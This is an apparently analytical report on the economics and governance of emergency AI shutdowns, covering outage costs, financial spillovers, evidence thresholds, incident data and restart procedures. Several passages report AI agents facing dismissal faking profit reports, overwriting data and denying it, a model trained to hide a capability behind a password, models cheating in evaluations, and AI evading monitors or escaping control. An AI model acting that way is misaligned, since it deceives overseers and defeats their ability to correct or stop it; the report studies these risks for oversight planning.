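The "share lost for good" is the part of the work that no fallback covers and that nobody makes up later.

PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports that roughly 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, which is the best starting point for the number of users. Some of them use it only for leisure, while many people work with free accounts or with other models, so the low case uses 100 million users and the high case 200 million.

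The other inputs are assumptions. In the low case, AI saves each user 15 minutes per working day and an hour is worth $20. In the high case, it saves an hour, worth $40. The time saved is then worth $500 million per working day in the low case and $8 billion in the high case. Over a year of 250 working days, the low case comes to $125 billion, slightly more than customers pay OpenAI and Anthropic. The high case comes to $2 trillion, or almost 2 per cent of world output.

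The share lost for good depends on how long the shutdown lasts. It rises at first, because many tasks can be put off for a day but few for a month. Over a year, firms can hire people, buy other software and reorganise, so the share should fall again.

| Length of shutdown | Share lost for good, low and high | Loss, low case | Loss, high case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 working day | 20% and 50% | $0.1 billion | $4 billion |
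| 1 month (21 working days) | 40% and 80% | $4 billion | $134 billion |
| 1 year (250 working days) | 25% and 75% | $31 billion | $1.5 trillion |

The high case is 30 to 50 times the low one. Much of that gap comes from the hours saved, which differ by a factor of four, so better data on working time would improve the estimate more than better data on the number of users. In the high case, a month's shutdown would lose only about 0.1 per cent of a year's world output, and a year's shutdown about 1.3 per cent. The year-long loss would seriously reduce growth, but it is less than a tenth of the $16.7 trillion.

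The calculation could understate losses for firms that have handed whole processes to agents. If an agent that approves orders overnight stops, a warehouse may have nothing to ship in the morning, even though the agent wasn't saving any particular person an hour. A delay to a 15-minute task can hold up a day's work for everyone who depends on the result. The calculation could also overstate losses, because people don't always use the time they save productively and spend some of it correcting the model's mistakes.

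The table also assumes that every frontier model stops. The share permanently lost would be much smaller if customers could move to a competitor.

### What real outages have cost

Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023 is the closest precedent for a country losing access to a model. Italian developers' output did not change significantly overall, which would put the loss for that group near zero. This supports the low case for people who use AI as an optional aid, but it is little evidence about businesses that run agents.

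On 12 November 2026, a fault linked to a recent network upgrade caused a larger outage, disabling much of Microsoft's email and office software. According to Actualno's *Над 7 млрд. долара щети* (2026), a Bulgarian report, the outage lasted more than 35 hours, and business customers got their service back last. Barik's *Microsoft global outage* reports that Outlook users had trouble opening their mailboxes and Teams users could not easily schedule meetings, but calls and chat largely continued. It also reports that IndiGo and Air India had problems with email, but their flights ran as normal.

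People also found substitutes. Actualno reports that British health services switched to paper records and backup systems, and that a financial company in Taiwan confirmed share trades by fax. Another Taiwanese company had to cancel a bond buyback rather than just delay it.

The consultancy Anderson Economic Group estimated that an outage cost employers and users roughly $7 billion and affected about 420 million people, or about $17 per person, according to CBS News' *Epic tech fails now do more economic harm than many natural disasters* (2026). At the same rate, an outage of similar length affecting 100 to 200 million AI users would cost $1.7 billion to $3.3 billion.

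The result can also be scaled by the price of the service. Realitatea Financiară's *Microsoft își cere scuze pentru pana globală* (2026) reports that customers pay about $800 million a day for the subscriptions that failed. That is nearly $1.2 billion over 35 hours, so the estimated losses were about six times what customers had paid. OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $430 million in 35 hours, so at the same ratio, losing their services for that long would cause losses of about $2.6 billion.

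The two results agree closely, but both depend on the same $7 billion figure, which is one firm's quick estimate. Both also assume that losing AI is as disruptive as losing email. For most offices it probably isn't yet, because people need email to reach each other, while someone without AI can usually still do the task, but more slowly. A one-day worldwide shutdown at the end of 2026 would therefore probably cost a few billion dollars at most.

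In July 2024, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Semafor's *CrowdStrike's IT outage costs companies over $5B* (2024) reports that the insurer Parametrix estimated the loss at $5.4 billion for Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft. The worldwide cost may have reached $15 billion. That would be nearly $1,800 per computer, about a hundred times the loss per person in the Microsoft outage.

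| Event | Estimated loss | Reach | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackout in the north-eastern US and Canada, 2003 | $10.7 billion, adjusted for inflation | 50 million people | About $214 per person |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Perhaps $15 billion | 8.5 million computers | About $1,800 per computer |
| Microsoft, 2026 | About $7 billion | 420 million people | About $17 per person |

The difference comes from what the computers were doing. *CrowdStrike Outage Drained $5.4 Billion From Fortune 500* (Snider, 2024) reports that the failure hit every airline in the Fortune 500 and cost healthcare $1.9 billion and banking $1.4 billion. Staff could not work around a crashed computer the way they could a missing mailbox, and technicians had to repair each computer by hand.

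Losing a frontier model would resemble the Microsoft outage if the model was drafting emails, but the CrowdStrike outage if its agents were running a check-in system with nobody to replace them. The number of users is therefore a poor guide to the damage, because losing one agent in a critical role may do more harm than thousands of people losing a chatbot.

Losses from the CrowdStrike outage suggest an upper limit on what a shutdown would cost large American companies today. More than half of the Fortune 500 each pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). If a shutdown cost 250 of them $43.6 million each, the average company's loss in the CrowdStrike outage, the total would be $10.9 billion. The real figure should be much lower, because a company that spends $100,000 a year on a model rarely depends on it as much as on its computers.

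Insurance would probably cover little of the loss. Parametrix expected insurers to cover only 10 to 20 per cent of what Fortune 500 companies lost in the CrowdStrike outage. Customers cut off from a model by a lawful order might recover even less if their policies cover only faults and attacks.

### Why a short outage hardly shows in GDP

Anderson Economic Group estimated that the Microsoft outage and a nationwide halt to US flights the next day together cost the United States $6.1 billion. Subtracting $1.9 billion for the flights leaves $4.2 billion, or less than 0.06 per cent of what the US economy produces in a quarter (its quarterly gross domestic product, or GDP).

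Even that fraction would not all show up as lower GDP. An email sent on Monday instead of Thursday still falls in the same quarter. Microsoft extended the time limit for delivering email to 48 hours so that delayed messages would not disappear. Statisticians value most government services at what they cost, so a police officer who spends a day waiting for the system still adds a day's wages to GDP.

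Output lost in a longer shutdown is harder to make up. Suppose a firm can work 10 per cent above its normal pace for a while. It can make up a lost day in ten working days, but a lost month takes ten months, and many customers will not wait that long.

Firms also run out of cash. During the Microsoft outage, the Australian company Regal Shower Screens could not receive orders or pass them to its suppliers, and it lost an estimated A$30,000 or more in one day while still paying its staff. According to Al Bayan's *مليارات الدولارات خسائر محتملة من عطل «مايكروسوفت» العالمي*, the owner expected the backlog to delay deliveries even after service returned. A small firm can usually absorb one such day, but 20 of them might use up its savings and force it to lay off the people it would need to recover.

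Restoring service can take time too. Some of Microsoft's servers failed again when traffic returned, so the company brought its services back gradually. A developer that reopened a model to hundreds of millions of people at once would risk the same problem.

These effects explain why the table's loss for a month is more than 30 times the loss for a day, although a month has only 21 working days. After a few months, the daily loss of work should start to fall as firms adapt. The financial damage might not fall with it, because debts would continue to come due.

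### How the losses would spread through finance

A shutdown would first reduce the developers' revenue. Most of Anthropic's customers pay according to use, so its sales would stop almost as soon as the models did. Its five largest customers bring in about a quarter of its revenue, and if even one of them switched permanently to an alternative, the loss would continue after the restart. OpenAI relies more on subscriptions, which would continue at first, but customers might cancel or OpenAI might have to refund them.

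Developers might still owe large payments during a shutdown. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that Anthropic has $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027. OpenAI has committed to about $750 billion by the end of the decade. Whether an emergency order would release either company from these payments depends on contracts that outsiders cannot see.

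Anthropic and OpenAI could both survive a short shutdown. Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, before it raised more by going public. That would pay for the computing due in the next year and leave $61 billion. OpenAI had more than $130 billion at the end of September. Its quarterly revenue of $10 billion and operating loss of $10.9 billion imply costs of about $21 billion a quarter. If those costs stayed the same, it could last about 18 months with no sales. But if its computing commitments are spread evenly over four years, they average nearly $190 billion a year, which would use up the money in a little over eight months.

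Suppliers might therefore get into financial difficulty before the developers did. Hindustan Times notes that Oracle and Nvidia rely on OpenAI as a major customer. A cloud company that has borrowed to build data centres needs regular payments from the developer to repay its lenders. If the developer delayed those payments to save cash, the cloud company could miss its loan payments, and its lenders would then have less to lend to other borrowers.

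Many suppliers have also invested in their customers. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Broadcom, AMD, Micron and TSMC all took part in a $26 billion sale of Anthropic shares, according to *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (The Korea Times, 2026). In a shutdown, a chipmaker with such a stake would lose orders while its investment fell in value. International Monetary Fund (IMF) head Kristalina Georgieva warned about this "circular financing" in November. *Economists Horrified by What AI Industry Has Done to Global Economy* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the IMF puts the sums involved at more than $1 trillion, about two-thirds of it debt.

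Debt makes the situation more dangerous because the borrower has to repay it whatever happens to the business. When share prices fall, shareholders lose money but don't owe it to anyone. If a borrower defaults, however, the lender may be unable to repay its own creditors, so trouble in one industry can reach banks that never invested in AI. The debt in question would be about $670 billion, or two-thirds of $1 trillion. The warning does not include an estimate of how much output would be lost if borrowers failed to repay this debt.

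Investors would start selling shares before any company missed a payment. Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever, joining trillion-dollar club* gives market values of $1.75 trillion for Anthropic, $3.8 trillion for Microsoft and $3.6 trillion for Nvidia on the day Anthropic went public. Adding OpenAI, at its latest private valuation of $1.25 trillion, brings the total to $10.4 trillion. A 30 per cent fall, used here only as an illustration, would wipe out $3.1 trillion, though Microsoft in particular has large businesses that do not need frontier models.

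People who feel poorer spend less. If shareholders cut their spending by three cents for every dollar they lost, that fall in share prices would reduce consumption by about $94 billion over time. This is close to the high case for a month of lost work, so the financial damage from a short shutdown could rival the direct damage if the shutdown made investors doubt the industry's future profits.

Investment would fall as well. *From AI boom to economic bust*, an Oxford researcher's essay in the Korea Times, puts spending on the current AI build-out at $2.4 trillion. If companies cancelled a tenth of it, suppliers of chips, buildings and electrical equipment would lose $240 billion of orders. Some would lay off workers, who would then spend less. The researcher expects a market crash to hit retirement savings and consumer confidence, slow growth and possibly start a recession. The essay presents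 such a crash as certain, but this is only the researcher's judgement.

The lost work, the fall in wealth and the missing orders are better kept as separate measures, because adding them together would overstate the total loss. A company's share price reflects the profits investors expect, so the fall in its value and its lost future revenue are largely the same loss. Cancelled investment also frees workers and electricity that other industries can eventually use.

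### How would markets tell a shutdown from an outage?

Microsoft's shares hardly moved after the November outage. According to ABC Money's *Microsoft global outage hits 74 countries, stock barely blinks* (2026), they finished the next day up 0.17 per cent, although the outage had disrupted services in 74 countries. Investors expected engineers to fix the fault, and a day of lost business matters little to a company with quarterly revenue of $92 billion.

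The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 did not stop investors from buying Anthropic's shares either. Five months later the company sold them at $83 each, above its first proposed range of $70 to $78. This is encouraging evidence about a shutdown of two models that ends within three weeks, but weaker evidence about a longer one, because by November investors already knew the government had let the models return.

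Investors would care most about whether the developer could expect to recover its business. A two-week shutdown with published conditions for restarting might do less financial damage than a two-day shutdown after which the government said it could order another at any time. Officials therefore have a financial reason, as well as a legal one, to set out the conditions early.

The effect may be hard to measure even after a shutdown, because these shares already swing widely. Without any shutdown, Anthropic's shares briefly fell below their $83 listing price and then climbed to 45 per cent above it, a gain worth more than $600 billion at the company's listing valuation.

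### Why a shutdown is not the same as a burst bubble

A financial bubble bursts when investors decide that an asset will never earn what they paid for it. The IMF and the Oxford essay warn of that kind of event. Share prices, debts and investment could suffer similarly after a shutdown, but customers and policymakers would face a different problem.

After a bubble bursts, the models and data centres can still run. New owners might buy the equipment cheaply and lower their prices, which could benefit customers. In a shutdown, the equipment stands idle and customers immediately lose the service, which they can't get back at any price until the authorities allow it. The lost work in the table is therefore additional to the financial losses, whereas a burst bubble might cause little such loss.

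After a shutdown, on the other hand, most of the old customers would still want the service, so a developer with enough cash could recover quickly. A bubble, by contrast, bursts because the expected customers do not exist or will not pay enough. If the length of the shutdown were known, governments could help suppliers through it with loans. The same loans would be a bad idea after a burst bubble, because they would keep unprofitable data centres in business.

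This advantage shrinks as the shutdown continues. Chips become outdated even when idle, and customers who have rebuilt their work without AI may not return. A year-long shutdown could also burst the bubble that many investors already fear, and the economy would then suffer damage from both the shutdown and the crash.

If investors were already nervous, a shutdown could set off selling that would not happen in a calmer market. On the day Anthropic listed, the main American share indexes fell by more than 2 per cent amid a scandal at Nvidia and doubts about AI spending. Hindustan Times also describes investors in OpenAI as increasingly worried about its finances.

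### If containment reaches the power supply

The losses would be far larger if authorities had to cut electricity to stop an AI. Economists often estimate the cost of blackouts using the "value of lost load", the amount customers lose for each megawatt-hour of electricity they would have used but couldn't. It is much higher than the price of the electricity, because a shop without power loses its sales.

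Stix and colleagues apply this method to a scenario in which AI systems that manage energy cause longer and longer blackouts. They assume that 5 to 15 per cent of electricity demand in the European Union and the United States goes unmet for three months. They take their value of lost load, $10,000 to $15,000 per megawatt-hour, from a study of outages of 8 to 16 hours in Texas.

The calculation then runs as follows:

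- In the low case, 5 per cent of three months' demand is about 82 million megawatt-hours. At $10,000 each, the loss is $0.82 trillion.
- In the high case, 15 per cent is about 246 million megawatt-hours. At $15,000 each, the loss is $3.69 trillion.
- The average of the two is $2.26 trillion.

The appendix prints the low figure as $0.82 billion, but the inputs give trillions, and so does the average.

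The same method can be used to estimate the cost of blackouts that a government orders, although the scenario is about blackouts that AI causes. Americans use about 3,874 million megawatt-hours of electricity a year, or 10.6 million a day. Without any electricity, they would lose between $106 billion and $159 billion a day, at least 26 times the high case for a worldwide AI shutdown lasting one working day.

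It is also more than the United States produces in a day, about $80 billion. The loss can exceed output because people in a blackout also lose things that GDP does not count, such as the food in their freezers or the warmth of their homes. The 2003 blackout cost about $214 per person, which implies a somewhat lower figure of $73 billion for a blackout across a country of 340 million people.

A planned power cut could cost less per megawatt-hour than these figures imply, because officials could keep hospitals and water pumps running and warn people when the power will go off. A long cut could cost more, because backup fuel runs out and shortages of clean water or medicines become deadly. The Texas study covers outages of less than a day, so it cannot show which effect would be larger after three months.

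Even so, the gap is large enough to guide planning. A government that can disconnect a dangerous system at the data centre avoids most of the cost of disconnecting a region. Spending a few billion dollars on chip registers, inspectors and separate power controls would be cheap if it prevented a one-day blackout across the United States.

### What a long halt would give up

A lasting halt to frontier development would delay the benefits of better models, though it need not take away the ones people already use. *From AI boom to economic bust* predicts that AI will improve the treatment of chronic diseases such as diabetes and speed up drug discovery. If a halt delayed a life-saving drug by five years, some patients would die waiting for it, and later economic growth would not make up for their deaths.

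The economic cost of the delay depends mainly on how much growth AI would otherwise bring. The essay argues that even if AI doubled productivity in manufacturing, law and banking, total output in the United States and Britain would rise by only about 20 per cent, because those industries make up about a fifth of the economy.

If AI gradually raised output by a total of 20 per cent, and a halt delayed the whole process by five years, output would stay below its previous path until the delayed gains had fully arrived. The shortfalls would total roughly five times 20 per cent of present annual output, or one full year's output. For the United States that is about $29 trillion, spread over the decades the process takes. The loss would be worth less than that today, because people value a dollar in 20 years at less than a dollar now.

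A halt would cost far more if more optimistic growth forecasts are right. The essay cites Dario Amodei's prediction that American growth will rise from about 2 per cent a year to between 10 and 15 per cent. At 10 per cent, output after five years would be 46 per cent higher than at 2 per cent. The essay calls such hopes an illusion, and nobody has yet observed growth of that kind from AI. Because of this disagreement, any single figure for the cost of a halt depends on a forecast of how powerful AI will become.

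The same uncertainty applies to the harm that a halt might prevent. An AI that could raise growth to 10 per cent a year could probably also do more damage than today's models. It would be inconsistent to assume powerful AI when estimating the benefits of continuing but not when estimating the dangers.

Stix and colleagues estimate that, among those dangers, a pandemic started by terrorists with an AI's help would cost $14.4 trillion, by analogy with COVID-19, and a conflict between the United States and China would cost $5.5 trillion. For human extinction they give $543.5 trillion, the average of the world's total wealth and an older estimate that values each life at $50,000. American regulators normally value a life at several million dollars, which would make the extinction figure much higher. It is also doubtful whether money is a sensible measure of a loss that nobody would survive.

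For each of these harms, the expected saving from a shutdown is the cost of the harm multiplied by how much the shutdown lowers its probability, not the full cost. If a halt reduced the risk of the $14.4 trillion pandemic by one percentage point, the expected saving would be $144 billion.

Some smaller effects of a halt are both costs and benefits. The Oxford essay reports that up to half of all jobs in Britain and the United States are vulnerable to automation, and that chatbots threaten call centres employing more than 17 million people. A halt might let some of these workers keep their jobs for longer, but part of their gain would come at the expense of employers and customers, who would go without the savings from automation.

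## How much evidence should it take to stop, and to start again?

Anyone who orders an emergency shutdown may be acting on a danger that turns out not to exist. A simple rule weighs that possibility against the harm of doing nothing:

**stop when p × e × L > C**

Here p is the chance that the danger is real, e is the chance that the stop works, and L is the loss it would then prevent. C is the cost of the stop, which people bear even if the alarm was false. Dividing both sides by e × L gives the lowest chance of danger that justifies a stop:

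**p = C ÷ (e × L)**

Suppose agents built on one model may be about to attack banks and hospitals, and the attack would cause $200 billion of damage. The table compares two possible responses. All the numbers are invented, although $60 billion is close to half the high estimate for the work lost in a month-long worldwide shutdown.

| | One model, for a week | All frontier AI in one country, for a month |
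|---|---|---|
| Cost of the stop (C) | $0.1 billion | $60 billion |
| Chance that it works (e) | 50% | 80% |
| Loss it would prevent (L) | $200 billion | $200 billion |
| Lowest chance of danger that justifies it (p) | 0.1% | 37.5% |

A one-in-a-thousand chance of the attack is enough to justify withdrawing the single model. Justifying the national stop takes much stronger evidence, even though it is more likely to work. If the attack threatened only $50 billion of damage, the threshold for the national stop would be 150 per cent, so the stop would not be justified even if the attack were certain.

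Officials who could order either a narrow or a national stop should also compare the two. The national stop costs $59.9 billion more and raises the chance of success by 30 percentage points, which is worth $60 billion if the danger is certain. They would therefore have to be 99.8 per cent sure that the danger is real before choosing it over the narrow stop. A national stop makes sense mainly when a narrow one has little chance of working.

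The rule is less helpful for the most extreme measures. Suppose that shutting down power and other critical infrastructure over a wide area cost $10 trillion and had an even chance of preventing human extinction, which Stix and colleagues priced at $543.5 trillion. The rule would then justify the shutdown if the chance of extinction were above about 4 per cent. Nobody can estimate that chance precisely enough to tell 4 per cent from 0.4 per cent, so an official could justify almost any order by naming a large enough catastrophe. Gruetzemacher would guard against this by requiring extremely high-confidence verification before such a shutdown, but he concedes that it may not be available quickly.

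### When is it better to wait?

The rule compares stopping now with never stopping, but officials can often wait a day for better evidence. Suppose they put the chance of danger at 40 per cent, and a day's investigation would settle the question. Waiting would then have a 60 per cent chance of avoiding a needless $60 billion shutdown, an average saving of $36 billion.

The danger may grow during the delay. If the agents spread overnight and the chance that a shutdown would work fell from 80 to 30 per cent, the delay would cost $100 billion if the danger was real, or $40 billion on average once the chance of a false alarm is included. Stopping at once would then be slightly better. If the chance of success fell only to 60 per cent, the average loss would be $16 billion, and waiting would be better.

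A short stop may be better than either. Stopping frontier AI in one country for a day might cost $2 billion. If the stop kept the agents from spreading while investigators worked, it would be worth doing whenever the chance of danger was above 2 per cent. Officials could therefore begin a stop on weak evidence and demand stronger evidence each time they extend it. The expiring orders that Perez proposes would suit this approach.

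A stop can also be partial. If the danger comes from what agents do with their tools, a developer could cut off the tools and let the model keep answering questions. That would do little against a jailbreak that makes the model explain how to build a weapon.

Another way to gain time is to delay the irreversible effects of the agent's actions. Perez suggests that the law require this for certain instructions. A bank would hold a transfer before settling it, for example, and a deleted file would stay recoverable, so staff could check an alarm without risking the money or the data. He would limit the requirement to actions whose potential harm justifies the delay, with exceptions where waiting would be dangerous.

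### False alarms and late stops

Whoever decides whether to stop may not bear the costs in the formula. Suppose the developer in the example would lose $80 million by withdrawing its model, but would pay only $1 billion of the $200 billion in damage, through lawsuits and lost customers. The stop is then worthwhile for the developer only if the chance of danger exceeds 16 per cent, which is 160 times the threshold for society as a whole.

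Officials may order a shutdown too readily or too late, depending on which kind of blame they fear more. If an attack succeeds, the public will ask why nobody prevented it. But if a shutdown prevents the attack, people see only the outage and may conclude that the official overreacted.

People can fail to act even when the evidence is plain and stopping would cause almost no disruption. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Perez recounts that riders passed the man for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside them. A transit employee then stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later.

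False alarms are unavoidable when real dangers are rare. A monitor might raise an alarm for 95 per cent of real dangers, but also on 1 per cent of harmless days. If a real danger occurs on one day in a thousand, only about 9 per cent of the alarms will be genuine. If the threshold for withdrawing one model is a 0.1 per cent chance of real danger, an alarm is still ample reason to withdraw it. More than nine in ten withdrawals will therefore be responses to false alarms, even when the developer follows the rule correctly.

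Unnecessary stops could damage trust. Staff may respond more slowly to the next alarm, making that stop less likely to work. Customers may also leave for a competitor, which raises the cost of stopping. Developers can limit the damage by keeping the first step small and telling customers in advance that most precautionary stops will turn out to be unnecessary.

A long run of false alarms is also not strong evidence that the danger has gone away. Perez draws on the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's argument that a more capable system could better predict which attempts to gain power people would detect, and might make only those they would miss. Fewer warning signs could then mean the risk had become harder to see.

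### What happened in 1,213 incidents

Perez studied how often anyone stops a harmful AI system, using the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near-harms. The May 2026 version had 1,480 entries. He used 80 to develop his method, then had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify the other 1,400 by whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system, and whether a stop would have been feasible. Perez excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental, leaving 1,213.

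In 972 of these cases, or about 80 per cent, nothing stopped the system. Of the 241 stops, 76 were companies withdrawing their own systems and 58 were ordered by regulators or other executive authorities. An automatic technical cut-off, the closest thing to a kill switch, caused only 32.

A stop was possible in principle in all 972 cases. In 340 of them, somebody could have stopped the system but did not. In the other 632, something needed for a stop was missing. Perez called this gap legal if the means existed but nobody had the authority to require their use, and technical if somebody would first have had to build the means.

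| Type of harm | Legal gap | Technical gap | Share that was legal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |

A legal gap allowed American courts to keep using COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, after critics had documented its errors and racial bias. A fatal Tesla crash in 2016 is an example of a technical gap, because the car's Autopilot could not tell a white lorry from a bright sky. Of the 35 gap cases involving agentic systems, 30 lacked the technical means. In the formula, e is zero for those 30 cases, so better evidence of danger would not have helped.

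The 80 per cent figure needs some caution. Perez did not count withdrawals made after the harm was complete. A shopping centre that took its security robots out of service days after one hit a child therefore appears under "no stop". Stops that prevented all harm may never have reached the database. The catalogue also leaves out stops ordered against systems that turned out to be harmless, so it can show that stops were late or missing, but not how often stops would have been false alarms.

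The classification is uncertain too. Claude and Codex agreed on what stopped the system in about 80 per cent of cases, but they agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60 per cent. Perez settled the disagreements with his own review and rules he had fixed in advance. He also re-examined 24 mostly hard cases on which the models agreed, and changed the classification of five.

The finding that most gaps were legal depends heavily on one convention. Perez classified deepfakes and similar content spread through platforms as legal gaps, although he acknowledges that no technology can reliably screen such content in advance. Both models cited this convention in 249 of the 506 legal cases. Counting all of those as technical would cut the legal share from 80 to 41 per cent. That is a harsh test, since some would probably count as legal anyway. Perez's own check reclassifies only 78 cases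 and leaves the share at 68 per cent. The opposite pattern for physical harms and agents is more relevant to emergency shutdowns, but it rests on few cases and on the classifications the two models agreed on least.

### Who can supply evidence within hours?

The developer holds the logs and can try to reproduce the behaviour, but it has a commercial reason to play down a danger. Even an honest developer may rely on evidence the model has altered. Perez cites work by Yida Lu and colleagues in which AI financial agents facing dismissal faked profit reports, overwrote the original data and denied these actions when questioned. He also cites Teun van der Weij and colleagues, who trained a model to hide a capability unless the prompt contained a password.

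An independent evaluator has less reason to play down a danger, but needs access to the model. The European Union's AI Act lets a scientific panel issue alerts about general-purpose models, though it must rely on the European Commission to compel access. Dario Amodei has proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with the same access as employees and a right to publish. These evaluators could respond much faster because they would already know the systems, but Perez points out that the arrangement would rest on contracts rather than law. Evaluators can also be fooled. The UK's AI Security Institute found that every frontier model it tested tried to cheat and none reliably admitted it.

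An intelligence agency might be the first to learn that a foreign state has stolen a model's weights or is preparing an attack. But it may keep its evidence secret to protect its sources, so the company and the public can't check it. After the unexplained June directive, outsiders could not tell how strong the government's case was. One remedy is to let a judge or a few cleared specialists from outside the agency examine the evidence within a day.

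Victims can report actual damage, and they have no interest in keeping the model running. But they may not know what caused the damage. Hugging Face could see the intrusion in July but could not tell whose agents were responsible. A victim might also blame the wrong model, especially if several companies' systems were involved.

Banks, hospitals and other businesses that use a model may notice a fault before its developer does. The AI Act requires them to report serious incidents to the provider first and then to the authorities. Perez proposes that they report to both at once, and that credible evidence from a business trigger an official evaluation and a reasoned decision within a fixed period. Reporting to both at once would stop a provider from controlling the first account an authority hears. However, businesses usually cannot inspect the model to find the cause of a fault.

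Formal reports may arrive too late for the first decision. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares reporting rules in several places. The EU's voluntary code of practice allows two days to report incidents that seriously and irreversibly disrupt critical infrastructure, and five days for serious cybersecurity breaches. Officials who need an answer within hours will have to rely on phone calls and contacts they already have.

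Several reports are much more convincing if they are independent. Suppose the initial chance of danger is 1 per cent, and each report is ten times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. One report raises the chance to about 9 per cent, and two independent reports raise it to about 50 per cent. If the second source only repeats the first, the chance stays at about 9 per cent. At least five companies called US officials after Amazon raised the alarm about Fable 5, but unless they had run their own tests, their calls added little evidence.

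### Deciding the threshold beforehand

In an emergency, people may argue about both the evidence and the standard it has to meet. Somani and colleagues found that companies' safety frameworks do not yet take a consistent approach to escalating risks. Zhang and colleagues recommend that developers commit in advance to specific measures they will take if a model crosses a defined threshold. People can agree on these measures even if they disagree about how soon the danger will arrive.

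The Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI have proposed two thresholds for AI models. A model that approaches a "yellow line" gets more protection and oversight, and one that crosses a "red line" can face limits on its development or release. This matches the idea that less disruptive measures need less evidence than more disruptive ones.

Developers sometimes act only because they cannot rule out a danger, as Anthropic did in May 2025 when it strengthened the security of its model Claude Opus 4. This standard is sensible for extra security, which has little effect on customers. It would be a poor standard for a national shutdown, because nobody can completely rule out danger from a capable model.

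### Preparing to restart

Before engineers repair anything, they should copy the model's weights, the logs, the agents' messages and the list of unfinished tasks. The preserved weights are a copy of the dangerous model, so they should be kept on an isolated system that very few people can access. Perez recommends keeping essential records where an agent cannot alter them, and testing whether an institution can restore its services from offline copies.

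Before a regulator lifts the order, the developer should have to explain the cause, and someone who does not profit from the restart should reproduce the fault and confirm the repair. OpenAI skipped the explanation when it restarted its tests in early July, days before the attack on Hugging Face. If nobody can find the cause, the model should come back only with much narrower permissions, or not at all.

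A cautious restart could follow this sequence:

1. Engineers run the repaired model on an isolated system, using the tasks that caused the incident.
2. They restart it in the "safe mode" that Gruetzemacher recommends, without tools or outside connections.
3. A small group of users gets access and checks the results by hand.
4. The developer restores the tools one at a time.
5. Everyone gets access, and the extra monitoring continues for a fixed period.

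Each step needs a condition, set in advance, for returning the model to the previous step. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 also returned in stages, but no one had published a sequence beforehand.

A small trial can miss a rare fault. If the model misbehaves once in 100,000 tasks, a trial of 10,000 tasks has about a 90 per cent chance of missing the fault. Testers would need roughly 300,000 tasks to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. A model that deliberately hid its behaviour could pass a much longer trial.

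If the authorities have cut both power and networks, Gruetzemacher's framework suggests restoring them separately. Electricity could return while the networks stay disconnected. People would regain heating and refrigeration, but a surviving AI system still could not spread easily.

### Surviving copies and pressure to resume

It may be impossible to prove that no dangerous copy remains. Perez describes a similar difficulty with the app company Everalbum, which the US Federal Trade Commission ordered in 2021 to delete face-recognition models trained on users' photographs. The Commission had to rely on the company's sworn statement that it had deleted them, because outsiders cannot readily confirm a deletion.

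Requiring proof that every copy of the AI is gone could keep a service offline forever. Officials should also ask how much harm a surviving copy could do. A restart may be reasonable despite some doubt if the companies the AI attacked have changed their passwords and repaired the flaws it exploited, but not if a surviving copy could rebuild itself as soon as the networks return.

Pressure to restart grows each day because people can see what the shutdown costs but may not see the danger. In the national example, another day offline costs about $2 billion, while restarting too early risks a $200 billion disaster. Another day of repairs is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the chance of disaster by at least one percentage point. For the single model, which costs about $14 million a day to keep offline, a reduction of less than a hundredth of a percentage point is enough. Developers and officials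 can therefore be far more patient when only one model is shut down than when the shutdown is national.

Zhang and colleagues recommend a "blameless postmortem" after an incident, which looks for failures without trying to punish anyone, so that the people closest to the events will speak openly. Investigators should also record how likely the decision-makers thought the danger was when they ordered the stop and when they lifted it. Over many incidents, including false alarms, those records would show whether the decision-makers' estimates were accurate.

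## Why is it hard to stop when competitors may carry on?

When a developer stops, its competitors can win its customers and get ahead in research. Every developer therefore has a reason to carry on, even one that would like the whole industry to stop. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps to show when that reason outweighs the reasons to stop and what would weaken it.

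### Two developers and a warning

Suppose two equally strong developers, A and B, both learn that the next generation of models might escape human control. Each can stop work on it for six months or carry on. The amounts are invented:

- If only one carries on, it gains $10 billion of business and the other loses $10 billion.
- If both stop, each loses $2 billion in delayed sales.
- If both carry on, neither gains on the other.
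- If either carries on, there is some chance of a catastrophe that would cost each of them $400 billion.

A cannot protect itself from the catastrophe by stopping alone, because B's model is enough to cause it.

A 1 per cent chance of catastrophe costs each developer $4 billion on average. The table shows the results in billions of dollars, with A's first.

| 1% chance of catastrophe | B stops | B carries on |
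|---|---|---|
| A stops | −2, −2 | −14, +6 |
| A carries on | +6, −14 | −4, −4 |

Competitors A and B are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by carrying on, whatever the other does, so both carry on and lose $4 billion each. They would have lost only $2 billion each if both had stopped.

Now suppose both believe that the chance of catastrophe is 5 per cent, which makes the average cost $20 billion each.

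| 5% chance of catastrophe | B stops | B carries on |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | −2, −2 | −30, −10 |
| A carries on | −10, −30 | −20, −20 |

If B stops, A now prefers to stop too, because the extra business is no longer worth the danger. But if B carries on, A still prefers to carry on, because stopping would lose it business and it would face the danger anyway. This is an assurance game, in which each side will stop if it is confident enough that the other will. With these numbers, A will stop only if it thinks B is at least 56 per cent likely to stop. If the chance of catastrophe were 10 per cent, 26 per cent would be enough.

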